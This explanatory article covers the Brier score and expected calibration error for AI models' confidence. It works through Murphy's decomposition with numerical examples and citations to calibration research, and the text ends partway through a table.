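# Brier score and expected calibration error: how summary scores mix accuracy with calibration

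## What do the Brier score and calibration error measure?

The Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) grade probabilities against actual outcomes. A US meteorologist proposed the Brier score in 1950 to check weather forecasts. Machine learning researchers now use both scores on AI systems, many of which attach a probability to each answer. For example, a language model can answer a chemistry question and add that the answer is 80% likely to be right. Lower is better on both scores. Papers often report them side by side as measures of calibration, but the Brier score also depends on how well a model's probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Some AI safety researchers therefore prefer calibration error, which they regard as less likely to improve merely because a model has become more capable.

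### From rain forecasts to model answers

The UK Met Office used to explain on its website that an 80% chance of rain means it should rain on about 80% of the days with that forecast over the long run. One dry day doesn't make the forecast wrong, because it allowed a 20% chance of no rain. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes this explanation and stresses the long run, because a single forecast can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Testing calibration requires many forecasts, grouped by the probability they gave.

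Cleve Hallenbeck published a test of this kind in 1920, with 123 rain forecasts grouped into bands ten percentage points wide. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%. It followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23%.

A reliability diagram plots such a table, with the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and the share of those forecasts that came true on the vertical axis. Each band becomes one point, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal. Hallenbeck's point for the forties is at about 45% across and 53% up, a little above the diagonal, because it rained more often than he forecast. His point for the twenties is just below the line. Overall, his higher forecasts were about ten points too low, and he could have corrected this error by raising them.

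For a model that answers questions, "it rained" becomes "the answer was correct". Confidence is the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct, and accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency at every level of confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should be right. In symbols, a model is perfectly calibrated if

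P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Points below the diagonal now mean overconfidence: the model was right less often than its confidence implied.

Researchers obtain the confidence in several ways. An image classifier computes a probability for every category, and its confidence is the largest of these. Researchers can ask a language model to state its confidence. For example, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard academic questions, prompts models for a confidence between 0% and 100% along with each answer. Researchers can also ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to the word "true", or ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tried all three methods on one model and found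 it far better calibrated by the repeated-question method than by the other two. A calibration score therefore depends on how the confidence is obtained as well as on the model.

### The Brier score and its versions

The Brier score is an average squared error. The top-label Brier score looks only at the answer the model chose:

Top-label Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of questions, cᵢ is the confidence in the chosen answer to question i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The multiclass Brier score takes in the probabilities on all K answer options:

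Multiclass Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

where pᵢₖ is the probability on option k of question i, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for every other. Take a model that answers four questions with three options each and gets three of them right:

| Question | Confidence in chosen answer | Probabilities on the other two options | Result | Top-label squared error | Multiclass squared error |
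|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 and 0 | right | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 and 0 | right | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0 | right | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.1 | wrong | 0.64 | 1.46 |
| Mean | 0.85 | | 75% right | 0.175 | 0.395 |

The one confident mistake accounts for most of both averages. The multiclass version also depends on how the model distributed the rest of the probability. If the model had put all of the remaining 0.2 on the correct option in question 4, the multiclass error for that question would have fallen from 1.46 to 1.28, while the top-label error would have stayed at 0.64.

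The original Brier score, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), is the multiclass form. It ranges from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are always certain of the wrong outcome. Brier illustrated it with ten forecasts of rain or no rain, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another could have done no better than to forecast 30% every time, which would have scored 0.42. The forecasts in Brier's example therefore showed some skill.

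Later users rescaled the score in different ways. Silva Filho and colleagues keep the range from 0 to 2 but note that many people now use "Brier score" to mean half that value. Scikit-learn's widely used *brier_score_loss* function by default halves the score when there are two classes but not when there are more. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of how closely AI safety benchmarks follow general capability, divides the multiclass sum by the number of options, K. The four answers in the table therefore have a "Brier score" of 0.395 without rescaling, 0.198 if it is halved, 0.132 if it is divided by K, and 0.175 if only the chosen answer counts.

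Papers often report a "Brier score" without saying which version they mean, so the reader has to find the formula. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of stated confidence in 15 language models, uses the top-label version, as does *GRACE* (2025), a benchmark that compares the calibration of models with that of people. Ren and colleagues give the multiclass formula but explain its behaviour with an equation that belongs to the top-label version. Rescaling the score doesn't distort a comparison between models on the same questions, but mixing the top-label and multiclass versions can, because with three or more options the two may rank models differently.

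### Why honest probabilities score best

Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason for "hedging" or "playing the system", by which he meant forecasting something other than what they believed to get a better score. Statisticians now call such a score a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

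For a single yes-or-no event the proof takes one line. Let the event have true probability q, and let the forecaster report p. With probability q the event happens and the squared error is (1 − p)²; otherwise the squared error is p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. If the true chance is 70%, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a cautious 0.5 and 0.30 for a bold 1.0. Squaring the error makes the honest forecast score best. If the score averaged the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead, the expected score would be 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 and only 0.30 for 1.0, so the forecaster would do best to exaggerate.

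The second term, q(1 − q), is the expected penalty that remains for an honest forecaster because the outcome is uncertain. A model that guesses at random among four options with 25% confidence has an expected top-label score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* uses this score as its baseline. Five of its 15 models scored worse, so they would have done better on this score by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence.

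For the top-label score, the guarantee covers only the model's confidence, not its choice of answer. A model could earn a perfect score of 0 on a question by deliberately picking an option it could rule out and giving it 0% confidence. The multiclass score prevents this because it depends on the probabilities the model gives to all the options, whichever one it picks.

### Expected and RMS calibration error

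A Brier score exists for every single answer. Calibration error exists only for groups of answers, because it compares confidence with a frequency. To compute ECE, one sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|

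where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc_b the share of them that are right and conf_b their average confidence. The four answers in the table fall into two bins. In the bin at 0.9 both answers are right, so the gap is |1.0 − 0.9| = 0.1. In the bin at 0.8 one of two is right, and the gap is |0.5 − 0.8| = 0.3. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20.

The absolute value keeps opposite errors from cancelling. This model is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the second, and its average confidence (0.85) exceeds its accuracy (0.75) by only 0.10. That signed difference, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues report as the "calibration gap", shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on average, but it can be zero for a model whose confidence is wrong in every bin.

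RMS (root mean square) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ_b (n_b / n) · (acc_b − conf_b)² )

For the four answers, the RMS calibration error is √(0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09) = √0.05, or about 0.22. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS figure is never below the absolute one, as *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) points out; the two are equal only when every bin has the same gap. The square of the RMS calibration error is also one part of the top-label Brier score, as *AugMix* (2019) notes. *Humanity's Last Exam* uses RMS calibration error to grade stated confidence. Matta and colleagues describe calibration as the de facto standard for judging the confidence of language models, with RMS calibration error as a typical measure. When they compared three ways to read confidence, the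 error was 0.25 for repeated questions and 0.70 or more for the other two.

Four answers are too few for a real measurement. A bin with two answers can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, whatever the model's true calibration. Even with thousands of answers, the result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

ECE is much newer than the Brier score, but Brier had already compared forecast probabilities with observed frequencies, and he warned that a good match was not enough to show how useful the forecasts were. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced the single binned number in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, a 2015 paper on medical and other yes-or-no predictions. They used ten bins and compared the average predicted probability in each with the fraction of positive cases, not with accuracy. Guo and colleagues adapted the measure to classifiers with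 many categories by replacing the fraction of positive cases with how often the top answer was right, and most work on language models now uses this version.

Guo and colleagues' paper spread the measure because of its findings. On a standard set of images in 100 categories, an old five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Naeini's form of the measure and Guo's can differ noticeably on the same predictions. For 30 predictions over three classes, Silva Filho and colleagues get 0.187 when they treat the first class as the positive one, 0.179 when they treat each class as positive in turn and average the results, and 0.212 when they look only at the top answer. Below, ECE means the top-answer form.

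### Two models in opposite order

Both scores are zero for a model that is always right and always certain. For other models, the two scores can differ on which of two models ranks higher. For example, suppose model B gives every answer 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while model C gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time.

Model B's squared error is 0 on nine answers out of ten and 1 on the tenth, so its top-label Brier score is 0.10. All its answers fall into one bin, with confidence 1.0 and accuracy 0.9, so its ECE is also 0.10. Model C's squared error is 0.16 when it is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, so its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Its confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0.

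| | Confidence | Accuracy | Top-label Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 100% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model C | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 |

B has the better Brier score, and C has the better ECE. Both *GRACE* and *ConfidenceBench* state that a lower Brier score indicates better calibration. By that standard, B would be better calibrated than C, although B is overconfident and C is not. B has the lower Brier score because it is right more often, and correcting its overconfidence would hardly change that score. If B reported 90% confidence on every answer, its ECE would drop from 0.10 to 0, but its Brier score would drop only from 0.10 to 0.09. C, however, didn't need to know which answers were right to get a perfect ECE. Matta and colleagues point out that a model that always reports its own average accuracy has a calibration error of exactly zero, but its confidence doesn't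 help anyone decide which answers to trust. The same is true of B's confidence, which also never varies.

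## How does the Brier score split into a calibration part and a remainder?

Any model's top-label Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term. The calibration term is the part that would disappear if confidence matched accuracy at every level, and the refinement term is the rest. Correcting model B's overconfidence would have lowered its Brier score only from 0.10 to 0.09, so its calibration term is 0.01 and its refinement term is 0.09. Model C was perfectly calibrated, so its whole score of 0.24 is refinement.

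### The two-term split

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, and 48 of them are right. It gives the other 40 with confidence 0.6, and 16 of them are right. Let p(c) be the share of answers with confidence c that are right. Here p(0.9) = 0.8 and p(0.6) = 0.4, so the model is overconfident at both levels.

For a single answer, let y be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The error y − c has two components:

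y − c = (y − p(c)) + (p(c) − c)

The first bracket compares this answer with the other answers given at the same confidence. The second is the gap between accuracy and confidence at that level. Squaring both sides gives

(y − c)² = (y − p(c))² + (p(c) − c)² + 2(y − p(c))(p(c) − c).

When we average over all the answers with the same confidence, the last term, the cross term, is zero. Its factor p(c) − c is the same for every answer in the group, and its other factor, y − p(c), averages to zero because p(c) is the group's average of y. In the group at 0.9, each of the 48 right answers is 0.2 above the group's accuracy and each of the 12 wrong ones is 0.8 below it, so the differences sum to 48 × 0.2 − 12 × 0.8 = 0. In the group at 0.6, they sum to 16 × 0.6 − 24 × 0.4 = 0.

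The first term also simplifies. A share p(c) of the group has y = 1 and the rest has y = 0, so the average of (y − p(c))² is

p(c)(1 − p(c))² + (1 − p(c))p(c)² = p(c)(1 − p(c)).

It remains to average over the groups, weighting each by its size. With E for the average over all answers, the result is

Top-label Brier score = E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))]

The first average is the calibration term and the second is the refinement term. Within each group, this is the identity we used to show why honest forecasts score best, with p(c) as the true chance and c as the reported chance.

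| Confidence c | Answers | Right | Accuracy p(c) | (p(c) − c)² | p(c)(1 − p(c)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Weighted mean | | | 0.64 | 0.022 | 0.192 |

The calibration term is 0.022 and the refinement term is 0.192, so the Brier score should be 0.214. Averaging the squared errors of the 100 answers gives the same score. At 0.9 confidence, the squared error is 0.01 for each of the 48 right answers and 0.81 for each of the 12 wrong ones. At 0.6 confidence, it is 0.16 for each of the 16 right answers and 0.36 for each of the 24 wrong ones. The total is 0.48 + 9.72 + 2.56 + 8.64 = 21.40, or 0.214 per answer.

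The square root of the calibration term is the RMS calibration error, here √0.022, or about 0.148. ECE averages the gaps without squaring them, which here gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14. It is therefore not a part of the Brier score, but its square can never exceed the calibration term (here 0.0196 against 0.022).

Squaring also makes the calibration term small. This model's confidence is off by 14 percentage points on average, a large error, but miscalibration accounts for only about a tenth of its Brier score. A model that was five points off at every confidence level would have a calibration term of only 0.0025.

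### Murphy's three terms

Refinement depends on how often the model is right overall and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a split with a separate term for each. The algebra of the two-term split gives the same result as his long derivation.

Let a be the model's overall accuracy, 0.64 in the example. This time the starting point is the distance between each answer's result and the overall accuracy:

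y − a = (y − p(c)) + (p(c) − a)

Squaring and averaging again removes the cross term, because p(c) − a is also constant within each group. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove the general rule behind both steps: the differences y − p(c) cancel against anything that depends on the confidence alone. The average of (y − a)² over all answers is a(1 − a), so

a(1 − a) = E[p(c)(1 − p(c))] + E[(p(c) − a)²].

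The left-hand side is the uncertainty term. On the right, the refinement term comes first and the resolution second. Refinement therefore equals uncertainty minus resolution, and the Brier score becomes

Top-label Brier score = E[(p(c) − c)²] − E[(p(c) − a)²] + a(1 − a)

or calibration − resolution + uncertainty. In the example, the uncertainty term is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304. The resolution is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.64)² + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.64)² = 0.0384. The three terms give 0.022 − 0.0384 + 0.2304 = 0.214, as before.

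Resolution is subtracted because more of it is better. If the model had been right 64% of the time at both levels of confidence, its resolution would have been 0. If every answer at one level had been right and every answer at the other wrong, resolution would have equalled uncertainty and refinement would have been 0. Models B and C each used a single level of confidence, so their resolution was 0. On a reliability diagram, the calibration term is the average squared vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, and resolution is their average squared vertical distance from a horizontal line at the overall accuracy.

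*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) derives the same three terms more briefly by comparing the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts. The first set is the model's own confidences, which score 0.214. The second replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level, 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.4 instead of 0.6, and scores 0.192. The third gives the overall accuracy, 0.64, for every answer and scores 0.2304. The calibration term is the improvement from the first set to the second (0.214 − 0.192 = 0.022). Resolution is the improvement from the third set to the second (0.2304 − 0.192 = 0.0384), and the uncertainty term is the third set's score.

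Recalibration replaces each confidence with a better number without changing the answers. It can lower this model's score to 0.192 at best, because a rule that assigns one new number to each old confidence scores lowest when that number is the accuracy observed at the old confidence.

Resolution does not depend on whether the model gives higher confidence to the more accurate group. Suppose the model had swapped its two confidences, giving 0.6 to the 60 answers of which 80% were right and 0.9 to the 40 answers of which 40% were right. Its resolution would still be 0.0384, because the groups would differ in accuracy as much as before, but its calibration term would rise from 0.022 to 0.124. Prati and Johari give the extreme case of a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong, with the highest possible resolution and a calibration term of 1.

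In rain forecasting, the uncertainty term depends only on how often it rains, so it is the same for all forecasters predicting the same days. For the top-label score used with AI models, the event is "the model was right", so each model's uncertainty term is determined by its accuracy.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, divide refinement into a grouping term, for available information that the forecast left out, and an irreducible term, for chance. In their example, two kinds of case are equally common, and the event has a 90% chance in one and a 10% chance in the other. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and the Brier score of 0.25 is all refinement. The grouping term is 0.16, which a forecaster who could tell the two kinds apart would avoid. The irreducible term is the other 0.09. Kull and Flach had earlier separated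 the same two losses in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*. Recalibration reduces neither loss, because it uses only the forecast's confidence.

### When confidence varies within a bin

Both derivations group answers that have exactly the same confidence. This is practical when a model states round numbers such as 90%, but confidences computed from output probabilities are rarely equal. If all of them differ, every group holds a single answer. Then p(c) is always 0 or 1, and the calibration term equals the entire Brier score, as Prati and Johari point out. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidences into bins and use the average confidence in each bin as c.

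The three binned terms still add up exactly, but to the score of a slightly different model, one that reports its bin's average confidence for every answer. The actual Brier score differs from this sum by two further quantities, which Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derived for weather forecasts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty + V − 2W

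V is the variance of confidence within the bins. W is the covariance between confidence and correctness within the bins. It is positive when the more confident answers in a bin are right more often.

The Brier score equals the binned terms plus V minus 2W. Suppose that the 60 answers at 0.9 were instead 30 answers at 0.85 and 30 at 0.95, all in one bin from 0.8 to 1.0. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are unchanged, so the binned terms still add up to 0.214. If 24 of the 30 answers are right at each level, the variation in confidence carries no information about accuracy. V is then 0.0015, W is 0, and the actual Brier score is 0.2155. If 21 are right at 0.85 and 27 at 0.95, the variation is informative. V is still 0.0015, but 2W is 0.006, so the actual score falls to 0.2095.

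With wide bins, the sum of the three terms can differ greatly from the Brier score. Stephenson and colleagues calculated a Brier score of 0.19 for 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface at points along the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With only one bin, calibration and resolution were both zero, so the three terms added up to the uncertainty term, 0.25. The extra quantities were still substantial with five bins and shrank as the bins became narrower.

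Language models show the same kind of discrepancy on a smaller scale. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested two models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on four sets of factual questions. They compared the confidence that each model stated with the output of a probe, a simple statistical model that estimates from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. They split each Brier score into Murphy's three terms with ten bins of equal width. For the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B, the terms compare with the actual scores as follows:

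| Question set | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Sum of the three terms | Actual Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 | 0.187 | 0.184 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 | 0.464 | 0.455 |
| NQ-open | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.249 | 0.433 | 0.416 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.546 | 0.532 |

Xi and colleagues report a discrepancy of 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence, but their own figures show 0.003 to 0.017 for Qwen3-14B and at most 0.003 for Ministral-3-8B. For the probe, the sum is within 0.001 of the actual score on every question set.

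They attribute the discrepancy to the spread of stated confidence within bins, but that can hardly be the whole explanation. Variance within bins would make the actual score higher than the sum, but Qwen3-14B's score is lower on all four sets, so the covariance would have to outweigh the variance. On SimpleQA-Verified, this would require the stated confidence to have more than ten times as much resolution within bins as between them. A small difference in the calculation is a more likely cause. For example, the model was overconfident by 66 points on that set, so if the confidence used for each bin was about one percentage point above the bin's true average, the sum would be about 0.013 too high.

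Discrepancies of this size don't affect the main use of the split, which is to show why one score is better than another. On TriviaQA, the Brier score was 0.184 for Qwen3-14B's stated confidence and 0.081 for the probe. The probe's calibration term was lower by 0.051 and its resolution was higher by 0.057, so roughly half of the improvement came from better calibration and half from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

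For the terms to add up exactly, one of them must include the leftover, and authors disagree about which. Stephenson and colleagues add it to resolution because a simple recalibration can't remove it. Siegert's comparison of scores includes it in the calibration term. In the example with informative variation, the first choice gives a calibration term of 0.022 and a resolution of 0.0429, and the second gives 0.0175 and 0.0384. Only with the first choice does the square root of the calibration term equal the binned RMS calibration error. Prati and Johari also describe a method without bins. It fits the best non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy and computes the terms from that curve, and these terms add up exactly. Neither assigning the leftover to a term nor avoiding bins removes the sampling error in the terms.

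### The multiclass score

The multiclass Brier score depends on the probabilities that the model gives to all the options, so its split has to group answers by the whole list of probabilities. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, works out this general case. Let the model give the probabilities p₁ to p_K to the K options. Among all the questions on which it gives exactly this list, let πₖ be the share on which option k is correct. Applying the two-term argument to each option and adding up the results gives

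Multiclass Brier score = E[Σₖ (πₖ − pₖ)²] + E[Σₖ πₖ(1 − πₖ)].

In the multiclass score, the calibration term is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, so it is zero only if every probability is right. Suppose a model gives the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three options on every question, and the options are in fact correct 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The model always chooses the first option, with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, so its top-label calibration error is 0. Its multiclass calibration term is 0² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, because it swaps the probabilities of the other two options. Refinement is 0.24 + 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.54, and the multiclass score is 0.62.

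Murphy's three terms also have a multiclass form. The uncertainty term becomes Σₖ π̄ₖ(1 − π̄ₖ), where π̄ₖ is the share of questions on which option k is correct. In a test with four options and the correct answers spread evenly among them, this is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75 for every model. The multiclass uncertainty term depends only on the test, whereas the top-label one changes with the model's accuracy. A more accurate model therefore gets a better multiclass score through the other two terms, mainly resolution.

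This matters for the argument in *Safetywashing*, where Ren and colleagues use the two-term split of the top-label score to explain why the multiclass score, divided by the number of options K, follows accuracy. The two scores are the same when there are only two options, because the errors on both options are equal and dividing their sum by 2 leaves one of them. But the paper's main tests had more than two options, so the scores differ there. These tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and ImageNet, a set of images in 1,000 categories.

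Their main point still holds despite this mismatch, because a model that is nearly always right has little refinement left under either score. If a model gives the same list of probabilities for every question in a group, and its top choice is right with frequency t, then top-label refinement for the group is t(1 − t). Multiclass refinement also depends on how the correct answers are spread over the other options, but it lies between 2t(1 − t) and 1 − t². Both limits go to zero as t approaches 1. With four options, multiclass refinement is between 0.50 and 0.67 when the top choice is right half the time, and between 0.180 and 0.187 when it is right 90% of the time.

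Ren and colleagues describe RMS calibration error as essentially the Brier score without its refinement term. Apart from the square root, this is true of the top-label score but not of the multiclass score. Removing refinement from the multiclass score leaves a stricter measure, which was 0.08 in the example with three options even though the top-label error was 0. If the multiclass calibration term is zero, the top-label one is zero too.

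Grouping by whole lists of probabilities is seldom practical, because few questions share even roughly the same list. Prati and Johari simplify this by treating each option as a separate yes-or-no forecast. They group the answers by the probability given to that option, compute Murphy's three terms, and average each term over the options. Without bins, the averaged terms add up exactly to the multiclass score divided by K, which is Ren and colleagues' version of the score. This calibration requirement is weaker than the one for whole lists, because errors can cancel between questions where the model gave one option the same probability but divided the rest differently.

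### Other proper scoring rules

The split doesn't depend on squared error. Bröcker proves that the average of every strictly proper scoring rule divides into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, for any finite number of options. Let s(p, q) be the expected score of a forecast p when the true probability is q, with lower scores better. An honest forecaster would expect s(q, q), which Bröcker calls the entropy. Any other forecast has an extra cost, the divergence:

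d(p, q) = s(p, q) − s(q, q)

Under a proper scoring rule, this cost is never negative. Answers given with confidence c are correct with probability p(c), so their average score is d(c, p(c)) + s(p(c), p(c)). Averaged over all answers, the first part is the calibration term and the second is the refinement term. For the Brier score, the divergence d is the squared gap between c and p(c), and the entropy s(q, q) is q(1 − q), which gives the formulas already derived.

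The other common case is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If a model is 90% confident, it scores −ln 0.9 = 0.105 when it is right and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 when it is wrong. The entropy for this rule is the Shannon entropy from information theory, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The same 100 answers split as follows under the two rules:

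| Term | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.0220 | 0.0591 |
| Refinement | 0.1920 | 0.5694 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2304 | 0.6534 |
| Resolution | 0.0384 | 0.0840 |
| Total score | 0.2140 | 0.6285 |

The Brier score and log loss weigh the same errors differently. The group at 0.6, where confidence was 20 points too high, accounts for 73% of the calibration term in the Brier score but only 55% in log loss. Log loss gives more weight to the group at 0.9, where confidence was only 10 points too high, because it penalises errors more heavily when confidence is close to 0 or 1. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) applies Murphy's decomposition to predictions of average amounts as well, under a family of losses that includes squared error.

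The split is meaningful only with a proper scoring rule. The average absolute difference is not proper, because exaggerated forecasts can score better than calibrated ones. If the true chance is 70%, the expected difference is 0.30 for a forecast of 100% and 0.42 for a forecast of 70%. The "calibration term" for the 100% forecast would then be 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12, which improves the score of a miscalibrated forecast because lower scores are better.

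For a related reason, ECE is not the calibration term of any proper scoring rule. The expected score s(p, q) is linear in q, so under a proper rule the difference between the divergences of two forecasts must also be linear in q. The absolute gaps |p − q| that ECE averages don't meet this condition, but the squared gaps in RMS calibration error do.

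## Why do more accurate models tend to get better Brier scores?

Above 50% accuracy, the more often a model is right, the smaller its refinement term can be. If models differ more in refinement than in calibration, ranking them by Brier score will give much the same order as ranking them by accuracy. This tendency depends on which models we compare, and for the top-label score it can reverse when accuracy is below 50%.

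### A ceiling on refinement

The refinement term is the average of p(c)(1 − p(c)) over all answers, where p(c) is the model's accuracy at confidence c. The curve x(1 − x) is an arch: zero at both ends and highest in the middle. For a curve of this shape, Jensen's inequality states that the average of the curve's values never exceeds the curve's value at the average. The average of p(c) is the model's overall accuracy a, so

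E[p(c)(1 − p(c))] ≤ a(1 − a).

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of its answers and 50% of the time on the other half. Its refinement is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.17. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so the ceiling on refinement, which is Murphy's uncertainty term, is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the model's resolution. Refinement reaches the ceiling only if the model's accuracy is the same at every level of confidence. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, proves the same bound for medical forecasts that equal each patient's true risk.

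The ceiling is highest, at 0.25, when accuracy is 50%. As accuracy rises above 50%, the ceiling falls slowly at first and then faster. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy lowers it by only 0.01, but going from 80% to 90% lowers it by 0.07.

A lower ceiling doesn't guarantee lower refinement, because a less accurate model can be further below its own ceiling. The model in the example is 70% accurate and has a refinement of 0.17. A model that is right 75% of the time at every level of confidence has a lower ceiling but a higher refinement, 0.1875.

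### Constant confidence

The effect of accuracy is easiest to see in a model that reports the same confidence q for every answer. A share a of its answers is right, each with a squared error of (1 − q)², and the rest are wrong, each with a squared error of q². Its score is

Top-label Brier score = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, use this formula to argue that comparisons between models of different accuracy are unfair. For a given q, the score falls linearly as a increases if q is above 0.5, rises linearly if q is below 0.5, and stays the same if q is exactly 0.5.

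| Accuracy a | Ceiling a(1 − a) | Score if q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 | q = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A model with constant confidence has no resolution, so its refinement always equals the ceiling. Its score is the ceiling plus the calibration term, (q − a)². In the table, the score at 90% confidence falls from 0.57 to 0.41 as accuracy rises from 30% to 50%. Refinement rises by 0.04, but the calibration term falls by 0.20 because the model becomes less overconfident. From 70% to 90% accuracy, refinement falls by 0.12 and the calibration term by 0.04. An overconfident model's Brier score thus keeps improving as accuracy rises to q, partly because its calibration error shrinks.

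In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with seven billion parameters by rewarding it only for right answers to questions about several short texts. The model behaves almost exactly like the last column. It answered 63.0% of such questions correctly. A model that is always 100% confident should have a Brier score of 1 − a, and the trained model's measured score matched this, at 0.37. On six other sets of questions, its average accuracy was 53.9% and its average Brier score was 0.46, which also fits the formula. The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

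Confidence need not be constant for the argument to work. Yang and colleagues also consider two models that distribute their confidence in the same way over their right answers, and in the same way over their wrong answers, but are right at different rates. Let L₁ be the average squared error on right answers and L₀ the average on wrong ones. Both models then have the score

a L₁ + (1 − a) L₀,

which falls with accuracy whenever L₁ is smaller than L₀. Suppose both models give 90% confidence to four-fifths of their right answers and three-fifths of their wrong ones, and 60% confidence to the rest. Then L₁ is 0.04 and L₀ is 0.63. The score is 0.335 for a model with 50% accuracy and 0.099 for one with 90%. Yang and colleagues offer this as a limiting case to isolate the effect of accuracy, and they don't claim that real models differ in accuracy alone.

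### Which term varies more

Real models differ in calibration, resolution and accuracy all at once. How closely the Brier score follows accuracy across a set of models depends on how much each term varies within that set. Because the score is the sum of a calibration term C and a refinement term R, its variance across models is

Var(Brier) = Var(C) + Var(R) + 2 Cov(C, R).

If C hardly varies between models, nearly all the variation in the score comes from R. The model with the lower R then gets a worse Brier score only if its C is higher by more than the difference in R. The five invented models below have accuracies from 0.3 to 0.9, and their calibration terms are all between 0.01 and 0.05.

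| Model | Accuracy | Calibration | Uncertainty | Resolution | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
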